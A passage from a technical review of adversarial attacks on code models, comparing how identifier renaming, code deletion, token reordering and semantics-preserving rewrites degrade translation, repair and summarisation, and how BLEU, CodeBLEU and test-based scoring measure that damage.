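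An outdated reference can also hide an error. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2020 Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for a sentence about winning an election and for one about losing it. If the attacker changes "win" to "lost", the score against the original reference doesn't fall, although the translation now means the opposite of its source.

Their solution is to translate the output back into the source language. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, and x̂ and x̂′ the versions that come back. S measures how similar two sentences are. The effect of the attack is:

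```
E  =  S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′)
```

Comparing each sentence with its round-trip reconstruction needs no reference translation. In the counter function, `total` should still be there after translation from Java to C# and back, so the renaming would not lower the score. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the words in Chinese sentences, a Transformer model's reconstruction score fell by 95.6% on average.

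But a round trip involves two models, and either can fail. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a poor reconstruction doesn't show which model made the mistake, and adds a second round trip to separate the errors. With code, both models could also copy their input, which would give a perfect reconstruction without any translation.

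Round trips are also little help with summarisation and program repair. A summary leaves out most of the code, and many different bugs lead to the same repaired function, so the output doesn't contain enough information to recover the input.

In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that target one word, some of which try to make its translation disappear. An attack can do this trivially by deleting the word from the source, and the usual scoring counts that as a success. Using a bilingual dictionary, they found that 61% to 68% of the adversarial examples from three such attacks were invalid for this reason.

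They then set stricter rules. The attacker may not change the chosen word, the altered sentence must stay fluent, and the output must contain none of the word's dictionary translations. With these rules, the success rates of the three attacks on a Transformer model fell from 84.64% to 32.79%, from 53.89% to 10.60%, and from 45.59% to 34.47%. The test samples weren't identical, so the change in rules may not explain the whole difference.

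This design would suit program repair. An attacker could change anything in the faulty counter function except the minus sign and the function's name, which shows what the function should do. The attack would succeed only if the model failed to correct the sign, so renaming `count` would matter only if it prevented that correction.

Another approach compares how much the input changed with how much the output changed. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) recommends this because a model may have translated a distorted sentence correctly. In the renaming example, the altered input and output each have a BLEU similarity of 48 to their originals. The attack therefore scores 0.48 + 0.52 = 1 on Michel and colleagues' criterion, just too low to count as successful.

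When an attack renames a variable consistently, a simpler remedy for code is to rename it in the reference too. The perfect translation of the counter function then scores 100. This requires knowing which names correspond in the two languages, but the Java and C# functions share many of them. An edit that breaks the program has no such easy fix.

Outdated references can also harm training. Michel and colleagues trained translation models on altered sentences paired with the original references. When the alterations often changed the meaning, the models did worse on ordinary sentences. For German, for example, the chrF score fell from 49.30 to 46.15, but only to 48.85 when the alterations were swapped letters, which usually leave the meaning intact. Training a code translator on renamed functions with the old references could similarly teach it to ignore the names in its input.

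### Whether carried-over edits explain the gap

CodeAttack lowered the models' CodeBLEU scores by 19 points in translation and 9 in repair. Some of this loss must come from correct outputs that no longer match the reference. If the attack changes two tokens in a 40-token function and the model copies both changes into an output that would otherwise match the reference, BLEU falls by about 13 points. CodeBLEU falls by about 4 to 7 points if the syntax tree and data flow stay intact. Copied changes could therefore account for half or more of the loss in repair.

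They could explain the gap between the tasks only if they lowered scores more in translation. There is little reason to expect that, since the attacked functions have similar lengths. If anything, repair scores should fall more, because nearly every input token also belongs in the reference, whereas some C# tokens don't belong in a Java translation.

The published results allow a rough test. The table averages them across CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. "Input similarity" is the CodeBLEU score of the altered input against the original.

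| Attack | Task | Tokens changed | Input similarity | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | Translation | 2.0 | 66.1 | 19.1 |
| CodeAttack | Repair | 1.8 | 67.7 | 9.1 |
| TextFooler | Translation | 2.2 | 64.5 | 12.3 |
| TextFooler | Repair | 2.2 | 68.5 | 6.4 |
| BERT-Attack | Translation | 6.0 | 55.6 | 17.9 |
| BERT-Attack | Repair | 15.5 | 56.4 | 8.9 |

Each attack changed the inputs by similar amounts in both tasks, but lowered the models' scores by about twice as many points in translation. The gap is smaller without GraphCodeBERT, but translation scores still fall more under all three attacks.

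CodeAttack's altered inputs scored about a third below perfect. If the outputs had lost the same share of their starting scores, translation would have fallen by about 24 points and repair by about 20. Translation's actual loss was fairly close to its estimate, but repair's was less than half of its own. The estimates are crude, because an output that already differed from the reference had fewer matches to lose, but edits carried over from input to output can't alone explain why repair lost so much less.

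### What "repair fixes bugs" could mean

Jha and Reddy say that repair resists attack because it aims to fix bugs. This could mean that the model undoes the attacker's edit, that it copies most of the function and so limits the damage, or that the edit interferes with the original bug. They don't say which they mean, and they include no examples of attacked repairs.

A repair model can undo an attacker's edit only if the edit resembles the bugs the model learned to fix and the model can reverse it while preserving the rest of the function. Bug-like edits, such as a wrong operator, should therefore do little harm. A consistent renaming should do as much harm as in translation, because there is nothing to fix.

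The small loss in repair fits the idea that models undo the edits, but other evidence makes it doubtful that they do so reliably. CodeBERT seldom matched the developer's fix in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, so it wasn't good at fixing real bugs. Its training examples came from code that developers had committed to a project. Such code usually compiles, so edits that leave an undeclared variable or a stray bracket would have been rare among the examples.

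CodeAttack succeeded slightly more often in repair than in translation, with about as many queries. If repair models had reversed most edits, the attack should have needed more queries. But the success threshold may have been low, so an attack could have counted as successful even if the model undid part of the damage.

A repair usually changes only a few tokens, so a model can do well by copying the rest. If a strange token disrupts copying less than it disrupts translating, it would cause only one wrong token in a repair, whereas in translation it might lead the decoder to write a different statement. Attacks would then cause many small losses in repair and some large ones in translation.

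TextFooler's success rates and average losses fit that pattern. CodeBERT's BLEU score for repair was also close to the copy baseline.

But copying also reproduces the attacker's edits. A model that copied everything would have lost roughly as much as its input did, and the repair models lost much less. The difference is clearest with BERT-Attack, where the altered inputs lost 44 points of similarity and the repair models lost only 9 points. The attack changed 15.5 tokens in functions of at most 50, though that count may be too high if it treated pieces of words as tokens. Copying may explain why damage doesn't spread, but the models must also have avoided reproducing some of the edits.

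Another reason for doubt is that Jha and Reddy's repair models scored well below what copying would probably earn on CodeBLEU, even before the attack. The models therefore weren't copying very accurately, unless Jha and Reddy calculated CodeBLEU differently from other teams.

**The edit removes or replaces the bug.** If an attacker happens to change the minus sign in the faulty counter function to a plus, the model only has to return its input. If the minus sign becomes a multiplication sign, the bug is different but the reference output is still right. If this explanation is correct, attacks must hit the bug often, edits at the bug should do less harm than edits elsewhere, and some attacks should raise the score.

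An attack that chose tokens at random would usually miss the bug. If the bug covers three of 45 tokens and the attack changes two, at least one edit lands on the bug in about 13% of functions. CodeAttack ranks tokens instead, and it might rank those near the bug higher, but Jha and Reddy don't report where the edits fell.

The way CodeAttack searches is also evidence against this explanation. It looks for an edit that lowers the score, and an edit that fixes the bug would normally raise it. Since nearly every attack on repair succeeded, accidental fixes can't have been common among the final adversarial examples. They might have wasted some queries, but there is no sign of this in the query counts.

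Copying fits the evidence best of the three explanations, provided the models also restored some of the altered tokens. They may have restored them without detecting that they were bugs.

### Placeholder names as a possible cause

The numbered placeholders in the repair data make some tokens easy to restore. If an attacker changes `VAR_2` in the averaging function, the input still has `VAR_1` before it and `VAR_3` after it, so a model that has learned the numbering could restore `VAR_2` from its position alone. Translation models have no such pattern to use when an attacker changes `total`.

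This would explain how repair models could lose fewer points than their inputs do without being good at fixing bugs. It would mean that part of their apparent robustness comes from the dataset and might disappear on ordinary code. Placeholders could also reduce robustness by making ordinary names unfamiliar to the model. The published averages can't show which effect is larger.

Placeholders also hide what the code is for. The faulty counter function might look like this in the repair data:

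```
int METHOD_1 ( int VAR_1 ) { return VAR_1 - 1 ; }
```

Nothing here shows that the minus sign is wrong, so a model could fix it only by guessing that developers who changed similar code usually replaced a minus with a plus.

To separate the effect of the placeholders from that of the task, researchers could restore the real names in both the buggy and the fixed versions, using the dataset's tables of those names. They could then fine-tune the same models again and repeat the attack. If the models lost about as much as in translation, the placeholders would explain most of the gap. If they still lost only about 9 points, copying or bug-fixing would be the more likely explanation.

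## How summarisation and translation depend on names and on structure

A function called `avg_velocity` takes `distance` and `time` and returns `distance/time`. If someone renames it `density` and its parameters `mass` and `volume`, it still divides one number by another, but a correct summary now has to mention density. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show that renaming can change what a function means to a reader.

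A translation model has to carry these names across, but it can do so without using their meaning. A correct translation depends more on having every token in the right order. If the line were `time/distance`, the translation would have to change, whereas a summarisation model that overlooked the order might still write "returns the average velocity".

This suggests the hypothesis that an attack does more harm when it changes the parts of the code a model relies on for its task. Models would rely mainly on names for summaries and on the full sequence of statements for translations. Renaming should then do more harm to summaries, while deleting or reordering code should do more harm to translations, so which task is easier to attack would depend on the type of change.

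### Four attacks on the same four models

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test. It attacked four models, all now out of date, in both translation and summarisation: GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and UniXcoder (whose pre-training uses syntax trees). The translation data was the Java and C# set from CodeXGLUE, and the summarisation data covered six languages.

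None of the four attacks searches for the most damaging change, so the results don't depend on a success threshold or a number of queries, as CodeAttack's do. One of the printed examples is a Python function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
original:          def max ( a , b ) : x = b if b > a else a return x
new name:          def sum ( a , b ) : x = b if b > a else a return x
deleted subtree:   def max ( a , b ) : x = b if else a return x
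depth-first:       x return a else a > b if b = x : ) b , a ( max def
breadth-first:     : max def ) b , a ( x return = x a else if b a > b
```

The name attack replaces the function's name with a random word. When `max` was changed to `sum`, CodeT5 summarised the function as "Sum of two terms". The subtree attack deletes a random branch of the syntax tree and everything below it. The deleted code can be a comparison, as in this example, or a whole loop.

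The other two attacks reorder the tree's tokens. Breadth-first traversal goes through the tree level by level, while depth-first traversal follows each branch to its end before starting the next. A left-to-right depth-first traversal would return the tokens in their original order, but the printed examples run from the last token to the first, so the depth-first attack seems to reverse the code.

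The table shows the relative drop in BLEU. Translation scores are averages over both directions, and summarisation scores are averages over the six languages.

| Attack | Task | GraphCodeBERT | PLBART | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Translation | 4% | 26% | 5% | 6% |
| New name | Summarisation | 25% | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Deleted subtree | Translation | 44% | 87% | 42% | 51% |
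| Deleted subtree | Summarisation | 5% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Depth-first | Translation | 88% | 96% | 89% | 67% |
| Depth-first | Summarisation | 41% | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Breadth-first | Translation | 79% | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| Breadth-first | Summarisation | 35% | 56% | 48% | 38% |

Whether translation or summarisation suffers more depends on the attack. Replacing the name lowered CodeT5's translation score from 81.95 to 78.08 and its summarisation score from 19.55 to 14.84. Deleting a subtree lowered the translation score to 47.69 but the summarisation score only to 18.69.

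The reversal also holds for absolute drops. CodeT5 lost 3.87 points in translation and 4.71 in summarisation when the name changed, although its original score was four times as high in translation. GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder also lost more points in summarisation.

PLBART is the exception. It lost about a quarter of its score in both tasks when the name changed, and it was also by far the most sensitive of the four models to missing code. Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

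### Did the name attack reach the Java code?

The summarisation average does not show how much the results differ between languages. The name attack lowered CodeT5's score by between 20% and 41% in five languages, but in Java the score went from 20.31 to 20.34. Also on Java, GraphCodeBERT stayed at 18.72, PLBART gained 0.72 points, and UniXcoder lost 0.12.

The attack probably left most of the Java functions unchanged. With about 11,000 test functions, it would otherwise be a strange coincidence for the score to stay the same to two decimal places. Java summaries might instead not depend on function names, but that seems less likely because Zhou and colleagues seriously damaged Java summaries by renaming two identifiers.

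The translation results raise the same doubt. A faithful translation of a renamed function can't match the old reference exactly, yet CodeT5's exact matches fell only from 66.45% to 61.80%. If the names had changed, CodeT5 must have ignored the new name and guessed the old one in most functions. It could sometimes do that, for example when a parameter's type repeats the function's name, but probably not this often. PLBART's exact matches fell by almost half, so at least some of the inputs must have changed.

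Java is the only input language that the two tasks share. In Java, the name attack did no more harm to summaries than to translations, and for most models it did less. The claim that summaries are more vulnerable to renaming therefore depends on comparing Java and C# translation with summarisation in other languages.

The result for deleted code is more reliable. On Java inputs, deleting a subtree reduced the performance of three of the models by 15% to 19% in summarisation and 25% to 38% in translation. PLBART's performance fell by 46% in summarisation and 76% in translation.

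The MOAA renaming attack also succeeded more often in summarisation than in translation. This gives the claim about names some independent support, though MOAA's definition of success favoured that result.

### How much of the damage to translation is error

A correct translation should omit any code that is missing from the input. Suppose an attack deletes `total += score` from the C# averaging function. A perfect Java translation of the remaining code scores 90 BLEU against the reference translation of the full function. If the attack deletes the whole loop, a perfect translation scores 65.

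CodeT5 lost 34 points on average. Loop-sized deletions could explain all of that loss even if the model made no mistakes, while three-token deletions would explain less than a third of it. Chen and colleagues don't report how much code the attack usually removed.

The models also restored some deleted code, which a faithful translator wouldn't do. In one example, a Java constructor lost the left side of an assignment, leaving `= functionName;`. The model's C# version had `_functionName = functionName;`, which is probably what the programmer meant. However, it also wrongly shortened the constructor's name from `NotImplementedFunctionException` to `FunctionException`. CodeT5 still matched the full reference exactly for 32% of the functions with deleted code. In those cases, either the model restored the missing code or the other language didn't need it.

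It's hard to say what the right translation of reordered code would be, since the input is no longer a program. Some of the collapse also comes from models returning an empty string, which Chen and colleagues found could happen in cases where exact matches had fallen almost to zero.

Their retraining experiment is more informative. A model may fail on reversed code because the order matters for the task, or just because it has never seen reversed code. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the models on altered inputs paired with the original outputs:

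| CodeT5, BLEU | Unaltered code | Reversed code | Reversed code, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 81.95 | 8.70 | 46.94 |
| Summarisation | 19.55 | 8.90 | 17.88 |

After training on reversed code, CodeT5 summarised it almost as well as normal code but still translated it far worse. This is probably the study's best evidence that translation depends more on order than summarisation does. However, reversing a function doesn't destroy information, so longer training might have closed more of the gap.

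### Renaming attacks on summaries before 2022

Zhou and colleagues designed ACCENT, an early attack on comment generation, which is another name for code summarisation. The models they attacked are now only of historical interest.

As the velocity example shows, an attack that may choose any name can change what the function is about, and then a different comment isn't a mistake. ACCENT therefore allows only the five names closest in meaning to the original, according to word2vec, a method that places words used in similar contexts near each other. For single-letter names, it picks another letter at random. It tests how much each candidate lowers the BLEU score, ranks the identifiers by that drop and by how closely they relate to the whole function, and replaces the top two or three. It renames every occurrence, so the code still compiles.

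In one example, ACCENT renamed the method `bytes` to `toBytes` and the variable `output` to `rawOutput`. The comment changed from "get response as byte array", which matched the reference, to "get explicitly number of bytes from byte array". Few programmers would think the new names changed the method's purpose.

The table gives BLEU scores on Java when ACCENT could replace two identifiers. The last column shows scores for models defended with masked training.

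| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | After the attack, with masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 | 13.08 | 31.88 |
| Transformer | 44.58 | 13.23 | 40.10 |
| Graph neural network | 39.41 | 16.44 | 19.56 |
| CSCG | 42.39 | 8.85 | 18.37 |
| Rencos | 44.00 | 40.68 | 43.51 |

CSCG learns to write comments from code and code from comments at the same time. Rencos looks up similar functions in its training data and uses them to write the comment, which may be why two new names barely affected it. Scores fell less on Python, where the Transformer's dropped from 33.15 to 18.87.

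Masked training hides a few random identifiers in each training function and asks the model for the same comment as before. The training loss combines the normal version and the masked one:

```
loss  =  λ × loss(original code)  +  (1 − λ) × loss(masked code)
```

λ sets the weight of the normal version. The Transformer's score on unaltered Java code stayed about the same after masked training, at 44.84. Simply adding adversarial examples to the training data worked much less well, with scores of 18.10 under attack and 34.14 on unaltered code.

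The Transformer's recovery suggests that it could have written most of these comments without the names that ACCENT replaced. It had learned to depend on them because they were usually reliable. The defence helped the graph neural network and CSCG much less. Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran the search again on the retrained models. If they reused the old adversarial examples, a new attack might be more effective.

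### Summaries without meaningful names

Larger language models still depend on names when they summarise, at least for some kinds of code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are more recent than the models above but no longer the latest. They renamed identifiers in four ways, all of which leave the program's behaviour unchanged:

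- neutral labels such as `class1` and `var2`
- strings of look-alike characters that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

GPT-4o graded each summary from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference. ClassEval is a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems.

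| Code to summarise | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

(The text of the paper gives Llama's last score as 80.2.)

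The average loss was about 19 points for whole classes but about 3 for contest solutions. Le and colleagues explain that variable names in contest code are rarely informative. Their median length is about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so removing them took away little information. Contest code also tends to follow well-known algorithms that a model can recognise from the structure.

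One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and described how to win. Without them, it listed the updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells line by line and never mentioned a game. The second summary isn't false, but it leaves out what a reader would most want to know, so a low score here can mean that a summary has become less useful rather than wrong.

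GPT-4o graded both its own summaries and the other models', which is a weakness of the design. But it also had the largest losses, so bias towards its own summaries can't explain the overall result.

### Names that point the wrong way

Removing names makes summaries vaguer, but misleading names can make them describe something else. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions the identifiers of unrelated functions and asked for one-sentence summaries. They scored these with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order.

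Misleading names lowered the scores of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and a small DeepSeek model by 45% to 52%. The scores of four larger models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) fell by 23% to 32%. All eight did better with neutral placeholders than with misleading names, so the harm comes partly from the false information, not just the loss of the original names.

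Shen and colleagues also found that the summaries of code with false names were more similar to the description of the function that had supplied the names than to a random description, though still closer to the correct one. They then had models choose between the correct description and the one that fitted the false names. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, so the code alone was enough for it to choose correctly, but it was right only 76.11% of the time with false names.

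Function names had the most influence, although a function's name usually occurs only once. Replacing one function name left an average ROUGE-L score of 16.78, compared with 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable.

In a further experiment relevant to the hypothesis, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.75 on normal code. When every token in the function was randomly shuffled, it still scored 15.04, about the same as for intact code with placeholder names (14.97) and more than for intact code with misleading names (12.76). By this measure, misleading names harmed the summaries more than scrambling the code did. Shen and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and note that a one-sentence summary can earn points by getting the general topic right. A translator could not produce anything useful from the shuffled tokens.

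Shen and colleagues found only partial remedies. They told the larger models that names might be wrong and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before answering, which narrowed the gap. Training CodeT5 on code with placeholder names raised its score under misleading names from 11.69 to 14.95 but lowered its score on normal code from 22.64 to 20.85. Masked training had looked more effective against ACCENT in 2021, but that attack changed only two or three names, so the model could still use the rest.

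### Summaries that miss a change in the code

Chen and colleagues treated a summary that barely changed after a deletion as a sign of robustness, but it can also mean that the model isn't following the code. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made small edits that change what a program does and checked by hand whether the model's explanation reflected them.

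In one case, a method called `get_min` returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element first. After an edit, it returned the last element. GPT-4 summarised both versions as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". An unchanged summary counts as stable under a renaming attack, but here it is wrong because the edit changed what the method returns.

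GPT-4's explanations reflected the change in 49.3% of 150 edited versions of 50 human-written Python programs, and GPT-5.2's did in 85.3%, so newer models seem to follow the code much more closely. But the prompt asked for a plain-English explanation, which leaves more room for detail than a one-sentence summary. Khatib and colleagues also didn't vary the names, so it's unclear whether GPT-4 was misled by the name `get_min` or by the familiar look of a heap.

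There is little evidence on how newer models summarise code with misleading names. In Guzmán Lorenzo's small test, Claude Opus 4.6 usually described such code correctly, which hints that newer models rely less on names.

### Names in a task that shouldn't need them

The hypothesis also implies that models should still perform well after renaming on tasks that depend on every statement. Le and colleagues tested this with execution prediction, in which a model reads a program and predicts its output. The names in the program do not affect the correct answer.

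The experiment included only complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, with five runs of each. The table shows Pass@1, here the share of first predictions that were correct, averaged over the same four models.

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Neutral labels | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
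| Misleading names | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the averages. The largest single drop was Llama 4 Maverick's, from 80.2 to 56.4 on LiveCodeBench with look-alike characters. Each of the 37 programs in the ClassEval set accounts for almost 3 points, so the smaller differences there mean little.

Le and colleagues suggest that models have memorised some of these programs together with their outputs, and that familiar names trigger recall. To check, they wrote new inputs that should give different outputs and counted the programs for which a model still gave the original output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike characters and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the numbers were 9, 5 and 3.

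Memory plays a part, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the table. Misleading names suppressed the remembered answers more than look-alike characters did, yet they reduced accuracy much less. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old answer on LiveCodeBench, but its accuracy still fell from 99.3 to 91.8 with look-alike characters. A simpler explanation for this drop is that models, like people, lose track of which variable is which when the names are nearly identical.

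A name can also let a model answer without tracing the code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that recognised the method name `binomialCoefficient` in a Java program and calculated the answer from the well-known formula. This gives the right result as long as the name is accurate and the code has no bugs.

Names matter less when the answer is easy to find in the code itself. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable when nearby lines determined it. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, with no consistent direction.

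These results weaken the simple hypothesis that names matter for summaries and structure matters for everything else. A model may use names as a shortcut in any task where they usually help. Translation could be one such task, since a model can use a familiar method name to choose the library call in the other language. The studies by Le, Shen and their colleagues didn't include translation, so they don't show how much its quality would drop in these larger models.

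## Translation and repair judged by running the output

The perfect translation of the renamed counter function scored 48 on BLEU, and the unrepaired bug scored 76. A test that `next(1)` returns 2 reverses that order, because the translation passes and the unrepaired function fails. Tests don't penalise a model for carrying over a harmless change, but they count an unrepaired bug as a complete failure even if the rest of the function is right.

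### Which tests still apply to an altered program

A tester has to work out what result to expect. Asgari and colleagues note that doing this by hand is slow and error-prone, and they describe a way to avoid it. Since sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), a tester can check a sine program by comparing two of its results, without knowing the right value of either. Similarly, the tests for a function also fit every altered version that preserves its behaviour and every correct translation of it.

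The original tests can't fairly score a translation when the attack changes the source program's behaviour, because a faithful translation then fails them. Many of CodeAttack's edits would therefore be as hard to score fairly with tests as with BLEU. The tests still apply in repair because they check what the program should do.

Renaming functions needs care in both tasks, because tests call functions by name. If the attacker renames `next` and the model keeps the new name, a test that calls `next` will fail even though the output is right.

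### What tests miss

A test checks only the inputs its author chose. If a translation of the averaging function drops the fractional part of the result, it still gives the right answer for scores of 2 and 4, and goes wrong only when the average isn't a whole number. Tests also don't measure readability, so a translation full of meaningless variable names passes as easily as a clear one.

A pass-or-fail result also does not show how bad a failure is. A translation with one missing bracket counts the same as gibberish, and an attack that makes an already wrong translation worse leaves the score unchanged.

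Summaries can't be tested this way, because nobody can run an English sentence. A researcher could test a function that a second model writes from the summary, but even a good summary could fail. For example, "Returns the mean of a list of scores" leaves out what should happen when the list is empty. The second model could also make mistakes. Researchers can therefore use tests to compare translation with repair, but not to compare either with summarisation.

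### Rewriting programs before translation

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*, used tests to measure how well models translate rewritten programs. They collected 18 kinds of program transformation from earlier studies and sorted them by three criteria. Semantics means that the program still does the same thing, informativeness that it still conveys what the programmer intended, and readability that people can still read it as easily. These are some of their judgements:

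| Change | Semantics | Informativeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling `np.sinc()` instead of `np.add()` | No | No | No |
| Renaming the method `count` to `f` | Yes | No | No |
| Adding `if (1==0): print(0)` | Yes | No | No |
| Changing `a=1` to `a=1+0` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a block that catches errors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changing `a+=b` to `a=a+b` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In their view, only rewrites of existing statements meet all three criteria. Their attack, CoTR, uses four of these:

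- Loop exchange turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop or the reverse.
- Expression exchange makes changes such as `a+=b` to `a=a+b`.
- Permutation exchange reorders independent parts, for example by swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition.
- Condition exchange turns `a>b` into `b<a`.

They left out a fifth rewrite, between `switch` and `if` statements, because older versions of Python have no equivalent of `switch`.

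CoTR tries the four rules in every combination, which gives up to 15 altered versions of a function. If a rule fits several places, CoTR picks one at random. It runs the model's translation of each version and stops at the first that fails a test. If the model already translated the original wrongly, the function still counts as a failure.

The attack can't change some functions. The counter function has no loop, assignment or condition, so none of the rules applies to it. If the model translates the original correctly, the function also counts as a pass after the attack. The measured damage therefore depends partly on how many functions the rules can change.

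Yang and colleagues report the relative drop in Pass@1. Since the attack can only turn passes into failures, this drop equals the attack's success rate on the functions that the model had translated correctly. With BLEU, the relative drop and the success rate can give opposite rankings.

The test data is 200 pairs of Java and Python functions, averaging about 100 tokens. They come from AVATAR, a collection of code from programming contests, other online platforms and open-source projects. Ten postgraduate students wrote the tests, five for each function. The ten models had between 124 and 355 million parameters, and all are now out of date.

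| Model | Java to Python, Pass@1 | Relative drop | Python to Java, Pass@1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatGen | 73.5 → 59.5 | 19% | 71.0 → 60.0 | 15% |
| CodeT5 | 76.0 → 60.0 | 21% | 70.0 → 60.0 | 14% |
| PLBART | 70.0 → 47.0 | 33% | 22.5 → 17.0 | 24% |
| UniXcoder | 64.0 → 52.5 | 18% | 58.0 → 40.5 | 30% |
| CodeBERT | 40.5 → 24.5 | 40% | 29.5 → 15.5 | 47% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 43.0 → 24.5 | 43% | 36.5 → 26.0 | 29% |
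| ContraBERT | 38.0 → 22.5 | 41% | 29.5 → 18.5 | 37% |
| CodeGPT | 57.5 → 36.0 | 37% | 49.5 → 36.5 | 26% |
| CodeGPT-adapter | 67.0 → 45.5 | 32% | 57.0 → 40.0 | 30% |
| CodeGen | 59.5 → 45.0 | 24% | 51.5 → 37.5 | 27% |

(One of the paper's tables gives CodeBERT's final score in Java as 14.5, but the stated drop of 47% fits the 15.5 in another.)

The models lost 18% to 43% of their correct translations into Python and 14% to 47% of those into Java. CodeT5 and CodeBERT each lost exactly 16 points in Python, which was about one in five of CodeT5's correct translations and about two in five of CodeBERT's.

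In one published example, changing the loop type in a Java function caused CodeT5 to translate it into Python with syntax errors. In another, reversing a comparison led to Python that ran but gave wrong results. Neither change should affect a model that has learned what the code does.

Even before the attack, BLEU was a poor guide to whether a translation worked. CodeBERT's translations into Python scored 75 BLEU and CodeT5's scored 83, but CodeT5's passed their tests almost twice as often. Exact match is too strict, because only 27% of CodeT5's Python translations matched the reference while 76% passed, so most of the working ones differed from it.

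### Structure, names and training

Yang and colleagues also ran two attacks that mainly rename identifiers, ALERT and RADAR. CoTR did more damage than either in 17 of 20 comparisons (ten models in two directions). CodeT5 lost 21% of its correct Python translations to CoTR, 10% to ALERT and 7% to RADAR. This fits the idea that translation depends more on a program's structure than on its names. The damage can't come from an outdated reference, because the translations were judged by running them.

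The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the attacks use different search methods. In the example Yang and colleagues give, both renaming attacks also change the function's name. If the tests called these functions by their old names, some faithful translations would have failed, and the true damage from renaming would be even smaller.

Training on rewritten functions removed much of the weakness. For each training pair, Yang and colleagues rewrote both the Java and the Python function and kept the versions whose CodeBERT vectors differed most from those of the originals. They combined this with adversarial training, which shifts the input vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. CodeT5's relative drop in Python fell from 21% to less than 1%, and its translations still passed the tests for 74.5% of the unaltered functions, down from 76%.

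The fragility seems to come largely from the models' training data rather than being inherent to translation. But the training used the same four rewrite rules as the attack, so a different kind of rewrite might still cause errors.

A small relative drop can also hide a weaker model. With rewritten functions and no adversarial training, PLBART lost only 3% of its correct Python translations under attack, but its Pass@1 on unaltered functions had fallen from 70 to 51.5.

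### Large language models on the same rewrites

Yang and colleagues also tested two larger models, both now long out of date, without fine-tuning them. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 8% of its correct translations into Python and 30% of those into Java, while CodeGeeX lost 59% into Python and 38% into Java.

Wu, Li and colleagues ran a more recent test in *SoK*, a review of security research on AI for code published in December 2025. They tested six large language models on altered functions from CoTR, using five kinds of prompt that ranged from a plain request to one with four worked examples. The table averages the results over the prompts. Newer models have since replaced these six as well.

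| Model | Java to Python, Pass@1 | Relative drop | Python to Java, Pass@1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 → 83.9 | 6% | 79.8 → 75.2 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2 → 79.6 | 8% | 80.3 → 74.8 | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4 → 76.0 | 8% | 74.6 → 69.7 | 7% |
| o3 | 88.9 → 78.4 | 12% | 82.1 → 74.0 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2 → 73.9 | 13% | 79.5 → 71.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 → 76.5 | 13% | 55.8 → 38.4 | 38% |

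Except for Qwen3's translations into Java, every drop for the large models is smaller than the smallest drop among the ten older models in the same translation direction. Some of this improvement may come from how the models were tested. Wu and colleagues took the altered functions from the released dataset and the older models' scores from the original papers. Each older model was tested by searching for altered versions that would break it. If the large models were tested only on a fixed set of altered functions, they faced a weaker attack.

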